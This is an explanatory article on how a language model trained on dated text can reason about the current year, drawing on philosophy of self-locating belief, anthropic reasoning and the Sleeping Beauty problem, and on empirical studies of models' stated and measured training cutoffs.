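# How an AI trained on old data should reason about what year it is

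## Why a language model does not know the date

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing that stops at some date. People go on using the model long after that date, usually without giving it a clock. When someone asks it what year it is, it has to work out an answer from what it learned in training and whatever the conversation contains. What it should answer, and how confidently, is partly an engineering question. It is also a philosophical one, because decades before such models existed, philosophers were asking how someone who knows a great deal about the world can work out where or when they are in it.

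### Training, freezing and use

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. During pretraining, the developers' software has the model predict the next word or word fragment in a passage of text, compares the prediction with what actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the weights hold a good deal of grammar and fact. Post-training then turns this text predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. Anthropic says it pretrained its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, on large and diverse datasets for language ability, then did substantial post-training to make it an effective assistant.

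The developers then freeze the weights, so every user gets the same ones on the day of release and a year later. Ordinary conversation does not change them.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing, or almost nothing. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* explains that a model's knowledge tends to be thin on anything recent, so the cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. The deployment gap is the time between the cutoff and the moment the model is used. The same model may handle millions of conversations or tasks, called runs, on different dates. Each run starts from the same frozen weights, normally with no memory of the others, so every run has the same cutoff but its deployment gap depends on when it happens.

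The gap between a model's training cutoff and the date it is used can be months or years long. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives June 9, 2026 as its release date, with retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027. The gap was therefore a little over four months at release and will be more than sixteen months for anyone who uses the model in June 2027. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for the successor model, release on September 1, 2026 and retirement no sooner than a year after that, so the gap runs from about two months to at least fourteen. *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* also lists a much older model, Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, so a run of it in June 2026 had a gap of nearly three years.

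While a language model is running, it gets information about the present only through its prompt, which is all the text that reaches it: the deploying business's instructions, the user's messages, and any files or search results that come with them. The computer running the model has a clock, but the time reaches the model only if software writes it into the prompt. Many operators include the date, and when it is correct, most of the difficulty disappears.

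The training text is full of words like "today" and "this year", but they refer to the time when each author was writing, so the model can't learn the current date from them. In a newspaper from May 1926, "today" means a day in May 1926, and in a blog post from 2019 it means a day in 2019. No document in the collection uses it to mean the day the model is run.

### Knowing history and knowing when it is

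The belief that the war began in 1939 is true or false for everybody, whenever they hold it, and a reader can get it from a book. The belief that it is now 1939 was true for the people who held it in 1939 and is false for anyone who holds it today. A belief of this second sort is a self-locating belief: it concerns who, where or when one is, as distinct from what the world contains. (To speak of a model's beliefs in this setting is only to speak of what it would assert and act on, and how strongly. The question of whether a model has an inner life can wait.)

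*The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry, 1979) uses a series of short stories to argue that self-locating beliefs cannot be replaced by ordinary ones. In one, a professor wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it begins at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and goes. He moves because he comes to believe that the meeting begins now. His belief that it begins at noon cannot explain the change, because he held it all along. The explanation needs the word "now", or another word whose reference depends on who says it and when. Philosophers call such words indexicals, and "I", "here" and "today" are others.

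Perry also imagined two lost campers who trust the same guidebook but disagree about where they are. They might give identical answers to a true-false test of sentences from the guidebook. The test would reveal their disagreement only if it included a sentence such as "This is Gilmore Lake". The same holds for time. A model that had learned an accurate almanac of every year from 1800 to 2100 could pass any examination on the period and still not know which of those years is the current one. Actual models are worse off because they also lack facts about events after their training cutoff, but learning those facts would not by itself be enough for them to know the date.

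Most people adjust their beliefs as time passes without effort. Perry described how a person moves from thinking "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" to "the meeting has begun". The person believes the same thing about noon throughout, but in different ways that call for different actions, first preparing, then going to the meeting, then apologizing for being late. The adjustment fails when a person doesn't notice that circumstances have changed. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and wakes with his old beliefs, including that he is young. A model with frozen weights is in much the same position. Its statement that the Second World War began in 1939 will stay true, but its statements about the newest version of a program or who holds an office implicitly refer to the present, so they can become false even when every dated fact behind them is still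 correct.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gave an extreme version of the argument by imagining two gods who live in the same world and know every fact about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is. Each would learn something by finding out, so Lewis concluded that some knowledge consists in knowing that one has a certain property, such as living on the tallest mountain, rather than in knowing a fact about the world.

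Lewis's case of the insomniac is closer to a model's position. The man knows that he will lie awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978, and he knows well enough what the whole night is like, but he still wonders what time it is. Lewis attributes the wondering to a brief slice of the man, the one at 3:49 a.m., which cannot place itself among the others. A run is to a model roughly what that slice is to the insomniac. Even if the prompt included the model's release date, its retirement date and a full monthly chart of its use, the run would still have to find its own place on the chart.

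A standard reply to arguments of this type is that people can nearly always describe themselves in a way that fits nobody else, so an ordinary fact about whoever fits the description may be enough to tell them what they didn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains that such examples tend towards science fiction because an author has to block this reply by inventing gods with peculiar eyesight or amnesiacs with identical experiences, and intuitions about cases so odd may be a poor guide. With language models, such cases are common. If one person types "What year is it?" into Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and another types the same words in June 2027, with nothing else in either prompt, the weights and the input are the same both times. The program chooses its words partly at random, so the two replies may differ, but each possible reply has the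 same probability on both occasions, even though the correct answer is 2026 on the first and 2027 on the second.

Book learning is still useful when combined with evidence about one's own situation. Lewis discussed Perry's example of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a university library who reads everything he can find, including his own biography. He can never learn where he is from reading alone. But he can also see his surroundings, and if his reading convinces him that exactly one person is in surroundings like these, and identifies who and where that person is, he can work out who and where he is. The prompt gives a model similar evidence. If the user's message mentions a dated event, the model can combine that with its knowledge of history to infer a good deal about when it is running.

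### Centred worlds

We usually assign probabilities to beliefs by treating each belief as a set of possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete way things might be, including its whole history. The belief "The war began in 1939" corresponds to the set of worlds in which the war began that year. This method fails for "It is now 1939", because any world that contains 1939 also contains 1938 and 1940, so the belief doesn't correspond to a set of worlds.

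The remedy is to use centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world with a marked person and time, written as a triple (*w*, *t*, *i*) of world, time and individual. It is like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Lewis credited the idea to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who considered a cat that wants to escape from a dog to a roof. If a world contains one cat safe on a roof and an identical cat in the jaws of a dog, it makes no sense to ask whether the cat wants that world until we say which cat it is. For a model, the marked individual is a run. The belief that the war began in 1939 includes every triple whose world has the war beginning then, whatever the value of *t*. The belief that it is now 1939 includes only the triples whose *t* falls in 1939. Learning history rules out worlds, but it doesn't rule out any times within the worlds that remain.

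Lewis and Perry disagreed about where the self-locating element belongs. Lewis put it in what a person believes. Perry held that two people can believe the same thing through different mental states, and that these states explain their behaviour. Lewis thought Perry's scheme must work at least as well as his own, but with more parts. Other philosophers deny that self-locating beliefs are a special category. The dispute seems to matter little for estimating the date, and centred worlds have a practical advantage. Lewis found that replacing worlds with centred worlds changes very little in the standard theory of rational choice. One still spreads probability over the possibilities, revises it as evidence comes in, and uses it to weigh actions. One can therefore give a probability of, say, 0.6 to its being 2026 and 0.3 to its being 2027, even if both years belong to the same world and there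 is no doubt about which world it is.

### Evidence that needs someone to collect it

Assigning those probabilities is harder, because what evidence about one's own position shows depends on how it was obtained. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) begins with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, using a net that cannot hold a fish shorter than six inches. Every fish caught is more than six inches long, but this is not evidence that the pond has no small fish, because the catch would have looked the same if the pond were full of them.

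The net causes an ordinary selection effect, a bias that comes from the instrument. An observer-selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain someone to collect it. Bostrom gives the example of intelligent life on Earth. Its existence fits equally well with the view that such life arises easily on similar planets and the view that it rarely does, as long as both views imply that it would have arisen somewhere. Under either view, anyone who asks how easily intelligent life arises will trace their origin to a planet where it did.

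Selection also affects when a model considers the date. It can do so only during a run, no runs happen before the model exists, and more happen in months when more people use it. Reasoning that corrects for such effects is called anthropic reasoning, from the Greek word for a human being. The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the phrase "anthropic principle" in 1974 and later regretted it. In *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, an online version of his book's introduction, Bostrom calls the word a misnomer because the subject is observers in general, not humans in particular. The term is unrelated to the company Anthropic. Two rival rules for making the correction, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA), can give different probabilities from the same facts.

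### Three hypotheses and two models

A model with no trustworthy clock has three broad possibilities to weigh. The present may be the period its data describe, it may be months or decades later, or the date may be staged, meaning someone has deliberately given the model a false one. People have ordinary reasons for staging a date. A tester may want to see how a model behaves in a situation that has not yet arisen. A researcher running a backtest asks for a forecast as of some past day, to compare it with what then happened. A simulation may be set in another period.

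Two models serve as examples throughout. One is a current assistant with a cutoff of January 2026, such as Claude Fable 5. It is still in service, though the latest models Anthropic lists have a cutoff of June 2026. The other is a vintage model, which is a language model deliberately trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, in this case 1931. A real example is talkie. If someone uses such a model in 2026, the deployment gap is at least 95 years.

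| Hypothesis | Assistant with a cutoff of January 2026 | Model trained on text from before 1931 |
|---|---|---|
| Same period | It is about January 2026. | It is about 1930. |
| Later | It is some months or years after January 2026. | It is after 1930, perhaps by many decades. |
| Staged date | A tester working in October 2026 has written "1 March 2026" into the prompt. | A researcher has written the prompt as though 1930 were still going on. |

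The hypotheses overlap slightly, because a run with a staged date also has a true date, which is nearly always later than the cutoff. "Later" will therefore mean that the true date is later than the cutoff and that nobody has arranged the evidence to suggest otherwise. A wrong date that comes from an accident, such as a badly set server clock, does not count as staged. Different hypotheses can be true of different runs in the same world. The same weights could be run inside the developer's offices soon after the data end, by a customer a year later, and in a test with a false date in the prompt.

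## What year models take it to be

When nothing in the prompt gives the date, a language model asked what year it is usually names the year its training data end. The most thorough evidence comes from *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study that measured the year models assume it is in two ways, one of which never mentions the present.

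### Verb tense and the direct question

The indirect method relies on verb tense. The team gives a model the words "In 1960 there" and measures the probability it assigns to each possible next word. Someone writing after 1960 would continue with "was" or "were", while someone writing before it would use "will". The team repeats this for every year from 1950 to 2050, adding up the probability of "was" and "were" and, separately, that of "is", "are" and "will". The tense-implied year is the first year for which the second total is larger. (Present and future forms are counted together because English can use the present tense for future events, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled".) The five words account for more than 90% of the probability on average, so the method ignores little of what the model might write.

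The team applied this to 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. The tense-implied year missed the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It matched the cutoff year for four models, was one or two years early for eight, and was a year late for one. Adding a month to the phrase cut the average error to 0.75 years, even though the estimate for one model whose data end in December 2023 was January 2029. An older method, from *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), missed by 2.71 years on the same 13 models and was early every time. It looks for the date of the text that a model predicts best, which can be years before its data end.

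The direct method is to ask the model. The team used ten prompts, including "As of today, what is the year?" and a request for a story that opens with the current year, and averaged the years in the answers. In post-trained models, both methods give a result within one year of the cutoff.

### Where the stated year comes from

The two measures give the same year for different reasons. Van Adrichem and colleagues could trace both reasons in OLMo2, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, because its training data are public. OLMo2 was pretrained first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, better one. The data ran to December 2023, but the most frequent year in phrases of the form "In [year]" was 2008 in the first collection and 2010 in the second.

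At the end of pretraining, when asked directly what year it was, OLMo2-1B gave answers that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. The larger OLMo2-7B's answers averaged 2016. Both models gave their chosen year a probability of only about 6%.

Supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training, changed this. In this step, developers train the model on example requests paired with good responses. After fine-tuning, both models named 2023 on every prompt, with average probabilities of 60% and 52.5%. 2023 was also the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples.

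Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions or because it shows the model new dates. To separate these explanations, the team repeated the small model's fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a consistent answer, but the answer was 2021 and its probability fell to 19%. When they kept the examples and added 200 to every such number, the model's answer was 2223. So practice at answering questions is enough to make the stated year consistent, and the dates in the examples largely determine which year it is.

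The tense-implied year forms earlier in training. It was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage of pretraining, moved to 2023 or 2024 after the second, and stayed roughly there through post-training. Counting how often "In [year] there" precedes each tense in the same data gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second, so the model's choice of tense seems to follow the frequencies in its training text.

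Neither route accounts for the model being used after its data ends. The OLMo2 models were finished after their data ended in December 2023, so the answer "2023" was wrong, or within days of becoming wrong, the first time anyone asked. A model would have to learn to allow for this gap, for instance from fine-tuning examples in which the right response is "probably a year or two after my data end". Ordinary examples contain dates from when people wrote them, and the model learns to repeat those dates.

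### Telling a model the year

The obvious remedy is to put the year in the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with the line "The current year is", followed by each year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B fine-tuned with such a line stated the right year for 94.6% of them. A version without that training was right for 50.7% and was off by nearly seven years on average.

The tense-implied year hardly moved. It matched the target in 1.7% of cases, or about six of the 351, and it always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so even the matches came from targets close to the year the tense already implied. If the prompt declares that the year is 1988, the model will give the year as 1988 but still continue "In 2010 there" with the past-tense "was".

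The team also tried two ways of changing the weights, each with eight target years between 1988 and 2223. They fine-tuned on examples with all the years shifted, and they used weight editing, which directly alters a small part of the network to install a particular fact or association.

| Method | Stated year | Tense-implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the prompt, after practice with such prompts | Right for 94.6% of 351 targets | Right for 1.7% |
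| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Right for one of eight |
| Editing the stated year | Right for all eight | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the link between year and tense | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight |

Fine-tuning moved the tense-implied year toward the target when the target was a few decades in the future. A target of 2041 brought it to 2040, and a target of 2058 brought it to 2050. But it stayed at 2020 with a target of 1988, and at 2022 with a target of 2223.

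Most of these experiments used a model with about a billion weights, which is small by current standards, but the two measures also differed widely in some larger models. The team tested the prompt on nine more models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The largest Qwen model stated the right year for every target and got the tense right for 53.3%. None of the other eight reached 40% on tense. Qwen3.5-9B also stated the right year every time, but got the tense right for only about 1%. The largest Gemma model stated the right year only about 30% of the time.

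### One belief or several

If a model's beliefs are just what it would assert and act on, it is hard to say what year it believes it is when it answers "1988" but writes as if it were after 2020.

The tense may be only a habit, as when a person writes last year's date on a cheque in January without believing it is still last year. The way the model computes tense gives this some support. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the model's internal activity, at the last part of the written year, that governs which tense follows. When they copied in its value from a prompt about another year, the tense changed to match that year. This is much like how a model recalls a fact, so the model may be doing something closer to recalling that 2010 takes "was" than to comparing 2010 with the present.

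There is no better reason to treat the stated year as the model's real belief. The team found no consistent internal pathway behind it. Which parts of the network mattered depended on the wording of the question, and one line in the prompt often changed the answer. A model that answers "1988" just after reading "The current year is 1988" may only be copying the prompt.

The person with the cheque does have a belief about the year, because she uses the correct year for nearly everything else, such as working out her age, and she will correct the cheque if somebody points it out. It therefore matters which year a model uses in its other work, and the evidence on this is scattered. The Stanford team asked the OLMo2 models about 18 things that recur, such as the host of the latest Winter Olympics. An answer of PyeongChang would put the present somewhere between 2018 and 2021. The base models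 gave an answer that was right as of 2023 for only 4% of the prompts, a real but older answer for 81%, and an invented one for the rest. Fine-tuned versions declined to answer more than half the time. This third indicator points to an earlier and much vaguer present than the other two.

People take a month without a year to mean the most recent one. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, describes models that often did not, including GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. One answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. The author ran few systematic tests, and demanding a one-word answer probably made the models do worse, but a model with a firm sense of the present should not have given that answer.

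Programmers have reported errors in code and documents caused by models mistaking the date. In *Dealing with the model date vs current date*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complained that the model had rewritten code to treat every date after 9 July 2024 as a future date, although the program took the time from the computer's clock. *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* (2025) describes an assistant that entered 27 January 2025 as the current date in file after file on 7 October. These individual complaints don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a mistaken date can get into a model's work even when nobody has asked what year it is.

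Such a model seems to have several dispositions about the date rather than one belief. At least after fine-tuning, these tend to agree when nobody has mentioned a date, but they diverge when the prompt gives a date other than the one the model would assume. Putting the current date in the prompt therefore makes a correct answer to "What year is it?" very likely, but doesn't necessarily change how the model treats an event from last spring. Anyone assigning the model probabilities for different dates also has to choose which disposition to use. The natural choice is the answer it gives after reasoning about the evidence, because argument can at least affect that answer.

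### Models date their own cutoffs too early

Many models cannot correctly state when their training data ends, so a model that tries to name its cutoff year may name the wrong one. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,713 questions, roughly seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. The questions covered news events that nobody could have foreseen, such as the shooting of an executive outside a New York hotel in December 2024. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure identified dates when the average grade dropped. The researchers compared those dates with the developer's published cutoff and the cutoff each model gave when asked.

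| Model | Cutoff according to the model | Cutoff according to the developer | Drops in the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | September 2021 | July 2024 | September 2023 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 2021 | August 2023 | April and August 2023 |
| Grok-4 | Late 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 2024 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

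Developers had published cutoffs for 23 of the 35 models. Seventeen of the 23 gave an earlier date than their developer, six gave the same date and none gave a later one. Three of the six were Llama models from Meta, which answered December 2023 and may have had help. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) points out that Llama's template, the fixed text that software wraps around a user's message, includes a line giving December 2023 as the cutoff. But the template for gpt-oss also has a cutoff line, and in the test either that line did not reach the model or it did not help.

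Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-120b to be very conservative about what it claims to know, or that the model is poor at assessing itself. Another possibility is that later models learned the date from the web, which must contain a great many copied conversations in which a chatbot says its knowledge ends in September 2021. That was the real cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early and widely used OpenAI model, and several unrelated models in the test gave the same date.

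The models' answers are sometimes earlier and sometimes later than the measured drops. Mistral Medium 3.1, for example, answered November 2024, four months after the last drop in its grades. The measurements are also imperfect, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after its official cutoff even if it has read about them. Grok-4 refused 6.5% of questions about events before its first drop and 77% of those about events after its last.

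If a model dates its cutoff too early, its guess at the current year will be further off. Suppose someone asks gpt-oss-120b for the year in October 2026, and it works from its own estimate that its training data end in September 2021. If it doesn't allow for being used after that date, its answer will be about five years too early. Nearly three of those years come from misdating the cutoff, and the rest come from the time since the actual cutoff.

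### Why the last months of the data look thin

Even a model that judged its cutoff by where its knowledge ends would tend to put it too early. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, in retrospectives, court judgments, encyclopedia articles and passing mentions. So when a developer collects the data, most of what people will eventually write about the last few months does not exist yet.

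Suppose, for illustration, that people write 100 pages about each year during that year, 50 the year after, 25 the next, and so on. A collection that stops at the end of 2023 will have 100 pages about 2023, 150 about 2022, 175 about 2021 and nearly 200 about any year long past. 2023 will look half as eventful as a year long past, even if just as much happened in it. Within 2023, December will look emptier than January for the same reason. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) warned that a model may fail to retain facts that held only during a period its data cover thinly.

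Old pages in new collections make the problem worse. Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies large parts of the web at intervals, and a copy made in 2023 includes old pages that were still online then. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect using the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles. They took one version of each article for every month from April 2016 to April 2023 and computed a model's perplexity on each version, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The month with the lowest perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, as opposed to the cutoff its developer reports.

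RedPajama, an open model, had a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 in its training data, but its effective cutoff was in the middle of 2019. When the researchers searched the training data, they found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023, most of which had come in through web crawls. Software for removing duplicates had missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. The RefinedWeb dataset excluded Wikipedia's own site but still contained its articles, because other sites had copied them.

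A comparison between two sets of models supports this explanation. An earlier dataset, the Pile, includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 by design, and models trained on it matched that month sharply. Models trained on a version of the Pile without the repeats best matched an earlier date. So the effective cutoff depends on how many copies of each version get into the training data, and the newest version has had the least time to spread. The effective cutoff can also differ between subjects. The same method found no such lag for *New York Times* articles, which don't go through successive versions. Perplexity on those articles rose in early 2020, where the data stopped.

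The researchers had access to the full training data only for open models. One of them, Marc Marone, says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they analysed some closed models in the same way but could not verify the findings.

These causes may also explain an oddity in the LLMLagBench results. Pęzik and colleagues found that many models have two drops, and suggest that these correspond to separate stages of training. But about a dozen models from rival companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, show a drop in the same month, February 2023. That would be a strange coincidence if each drop reflected one company's training schedule. A shared cause seems more likely, such as the web text all the models draw on or the benchmark's questions.

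Stated and measured cutoffs still differ for newer models. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026), an independent list of developers' figures, gives 1 December 2025 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas *HindsightBench* (2026) measured June 2025. According to the same list, Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, one for when the training data ends and one for the date up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. The measured cutoff can also be later than the stated one. *Re-Search* (2026) reports that the developer's documents for DeepSeek-V4-Flash point to about May 2025, but that an audit of the model's behaviour put the effective cutoff in July.

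### Whether newer models allow for the gap

None of this would matter much if models reasoned that they were probably running some time after their data end. This reasoning is more important for some models than for others. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash with a January 2025 cutoff and a 19 May 2026 release, so if it gave its cutoff year as the current year, it would be wrong from the day it came out.

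Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of whether the models of 2026 make this allowance without a hint. The Stanford team tested its newer models only with a year already in the prompt. Informal evidence comes from the AI company Opper, which publishes logs of debates in which several models vote on a question and read one another's arguments. When one group debated the current year, GPT-5.5 answered 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.1 both answered 2024, citing internal clocks. In another log, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer from 2024 to "Unknown" after reading that the others disagreed.

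In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, one model chose 2026 and objected that the others had ignored that the date of use might differ from their knowledge cutoff. Grok 4.1 Fast replied that the consensus supported 2024.

A correct "2026" in Opper's debate logs does not establish that a newer model has learned to allow for the gap, because the model may have guessed the year or read it in hidden text. *Dating the Model* (2026) shows that the templates for Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss insert the current date above the user's own instructions, where the user does not see it. Some providers also insert the date. Qwen3's template contains no date, yet the model reported the correct one when called through the service OpenRouter with empty instructions and no internet access. In one of the debates that Opper logged, GPT-5.4 wrote that it had a system date indicating 2026, and DeepSeek V3.2 replied that it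 had no way to check.

A date in the prompt doesn't always determine what year a model takes it to be, since Gemini 3 has refused to accept a correct one. A cleaner test would use an open-weights model, with the researcher controlling the entire prompt, and ask for probabilities over several years instead of a single answer. A model that gave most of its probability to years after its training cutoff would be allowing for the time since then, whichever year it rated most likely.

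## Two rules for weighing possible dates

A model without a clock has to divide its probability among the dates on which it might be running. This is fairly easy given the number of runs on each date, but that number is usually unknown. The developer may keep the model in service for one year or for several, and the total number of runs depends on how long. Since 2000, philosophers have argued over a puzzle with the same structure, in which a sleeper wakes without knowing what day it is.

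### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes this puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes, she cannot tell what day it is. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

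She could be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. Elga argues that all three are equally probable. If she learned that the coin landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday or Tuesday, because the two wakings feel exactly alike and belong to the same possible world. Tails-and-Monday is therefore as probable as tails-and-Tuesday. Now suppose she learned instead that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whichever way the coin lands, so they could have waited until Monday night to toss it, and the timing of the toss should not affect her answer. She would then be thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, so she should give heads 1/2, which makes heads-and-Monday as probable as tails-and-Monday. Each of the three situations therefore has probability 1/3, and so does heads, since the coin landed heads in only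 one of them.

Lewis disagreed in *Sleeping Beauty: Reply to Elga* (2001). He accepted that Monday and Tuesday are equally probable if the coin landed tails, but he started from Sunday, when Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2. He argued that only relevant new evidence should change that probability, and that waking gives her none because she already knew she would wake like this. Heads therefore stays at 1/2, and the two tails situations get 1/4 each.

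| Beauty's probability | Elga | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, on waking | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Monday, on waking | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Heads, after learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Each answer has an awkward consequence. Lewis's answer implies that once Beauty learns it is Monday, she should assign a probability of 2/3 to heads, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. He accepted this, arguing that she has also learned that she is not in the future, and that such information about the future can override a coin's known odds.

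Elga's answer requires Beauty to change her mind between Sunday and Monday without learning anything that rules out a possible world and without forgetting anything, since the researchers give her the drug only after the first waking. She can even predict the change on Sunday. Elga's explanation is that her position in time is irrelevant to how the coin lands on Sunday but becomes relevant when she wakes, because if it is Tuesday, the coin must have landed tails.

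*Sleeping beauty and self-location* (Bostrom, 2006) rejects both answers and proposes a hybrid, in which Beauty gives heads a probability of 1/2 on waking and still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. This avoids both awkward consequences but seems to break the ordinary rule for updating. If she gave any probability to its being Tuesday, which would mean the coin landed tails, then ruling out Tuesday should make heads more probable.

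### The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions

The two answers come from two general rules, which Bostrom named in *Anthropic Bias*. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a reasoner treats itself as a random member of its reference class in the actual world. The reference class is the set of observers, or runs, among which the reasoner counts itself. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the reasoner treats itself as randomly chosen from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers.

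To write them as formulas, let P(h) be the probability of a hypothesis h before the reasoner considers its own position, and let N(h) be the number of members in the reference class if h is true. The probability that h is true and that the reasoner is one particular member is then:

- SSA: P(h) ÷ N(h)
- SIA: P(h) ÷ S, where S is the sum of P(h) × N(h) over all the hypotheses

SSA is like choosing a world according to its probability and then drawing one run from it. SIA is like pooling the possible runs from every world, weighting each by its world's probability, and drawing one. SSA therefore leaves each world's probability unchanged, while SIA multiplies it by the number of runs in that world and then rescales.

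If the members of the class are the wakings in the experiment, SSA gives Lewis's numbers and SIA gives Elga's. The members have to be wakings, not people, because there is only one Beauty. Bostrom made a similar change when he replaced SSA with a strong version, in which the members are observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's existence. A run can be treated like an observer-moment.

Suppose a model has 100 million runs in its first year. With probability 1/2, the developer then retires it. Otherwise, it has 300 million more runs in a second year. Each run has this information but no evidence of the date.

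| What is the case | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, and the developer will retire the model | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Year 1, and the developer will keep it | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Year 2 | 0.375 | 0.6 |
| **Total for year 1** | **0.625** | **0.4** |

Under SSA, early retirement has a probability of 0.5, all of which goes to year 1 because that world has no runs in any other year. The world with 400 million runs has the other 0.5, and a quarter of its runs are in year 1, so the probability of year 1 is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Under SIA, the world with 400 million runs counts four times as much as the world with 100 million, so early retirement falls to 0.2 before the AI has any evidence about the date. Year 1 gets that 0.2 plus a quarter of the remaining 0.8, which makes 0.4.

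If the prompt then shows that it is year 1, both rules drop the last possibility and rescale the others. SSA raises early retirement from 0.5 to 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. SIA raises it from 0.2 to 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, the developer's original odds. So SSA matches the developer's odds only before the date is known, and SIA matches them only afterwards.

Long-run frequencies alone don't decide between SIA and SSA, because the rules differ on which frequency a run should match. If 1,000 models went through this history and half were retired early, there would be 250 billion runs, of which 100 billion, or 40%, would be in year 1. SIA also gives 40%, so long-run frequencies seem to favour it, as they do in Elga's puzzle. But SSA gives 62.5%, which is how often someone would land in year 1 if they picked one of the 1,000 models at random and then picked one of its runs at random.

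### When the number of runs is known

The two rules agree when the number of runs on each date is known. If a model is certain to have 100 million runs in year 1 and 300 million in year 2, both rules give year 1 a probability of 0.25. In general, if there are N₁ runs on one date and N in total, both give that date a probability of N₁ ÷ N. SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the total number of runs under that hypothesis, which makes no difference when all the totals are equal. The rules therefore also agree when the total is fixed but its division between the years is uncertain.

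Bostrom discusses an example of this kind from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. You have an emerald and know about the plan, but you don't know which century you are in. If every recipient guessed the earlier century, 5,000 would be wrong and three would be right. The later century should therefore get a probability of 5,000 ÷ 5,003, or about 99.9%. This reasoning holds even though the recipients never meet and no lottery assigns anyone to a century.

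Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, argues that similar centred worlds deserve equal probability, a principle that covers such cases without assuming either SSA or SIA. Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people at their centres are in states that neither could tell apart from the inside. In one of his examples, O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight and knows he will wake at 1:00 and again at 2:00, having forgotten the first waking. When he wakes, he should give the two times equal probability. Remembering no earlier waking is no evidence that it is 1:00, because he would not remember one at 2:00 either.

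For a language model, two runs are similar in this sense if they have the same weights and the same prompt and belong to the same world. So when a model estimates the date, it should count only the runs with its current prompt. Suppose a model receives the exact same question 2 million times in year 1 and 1 million times in year 2. When it receives that question, it should give year 1 a probability of 2/3, even if its total use tripled in year 2.

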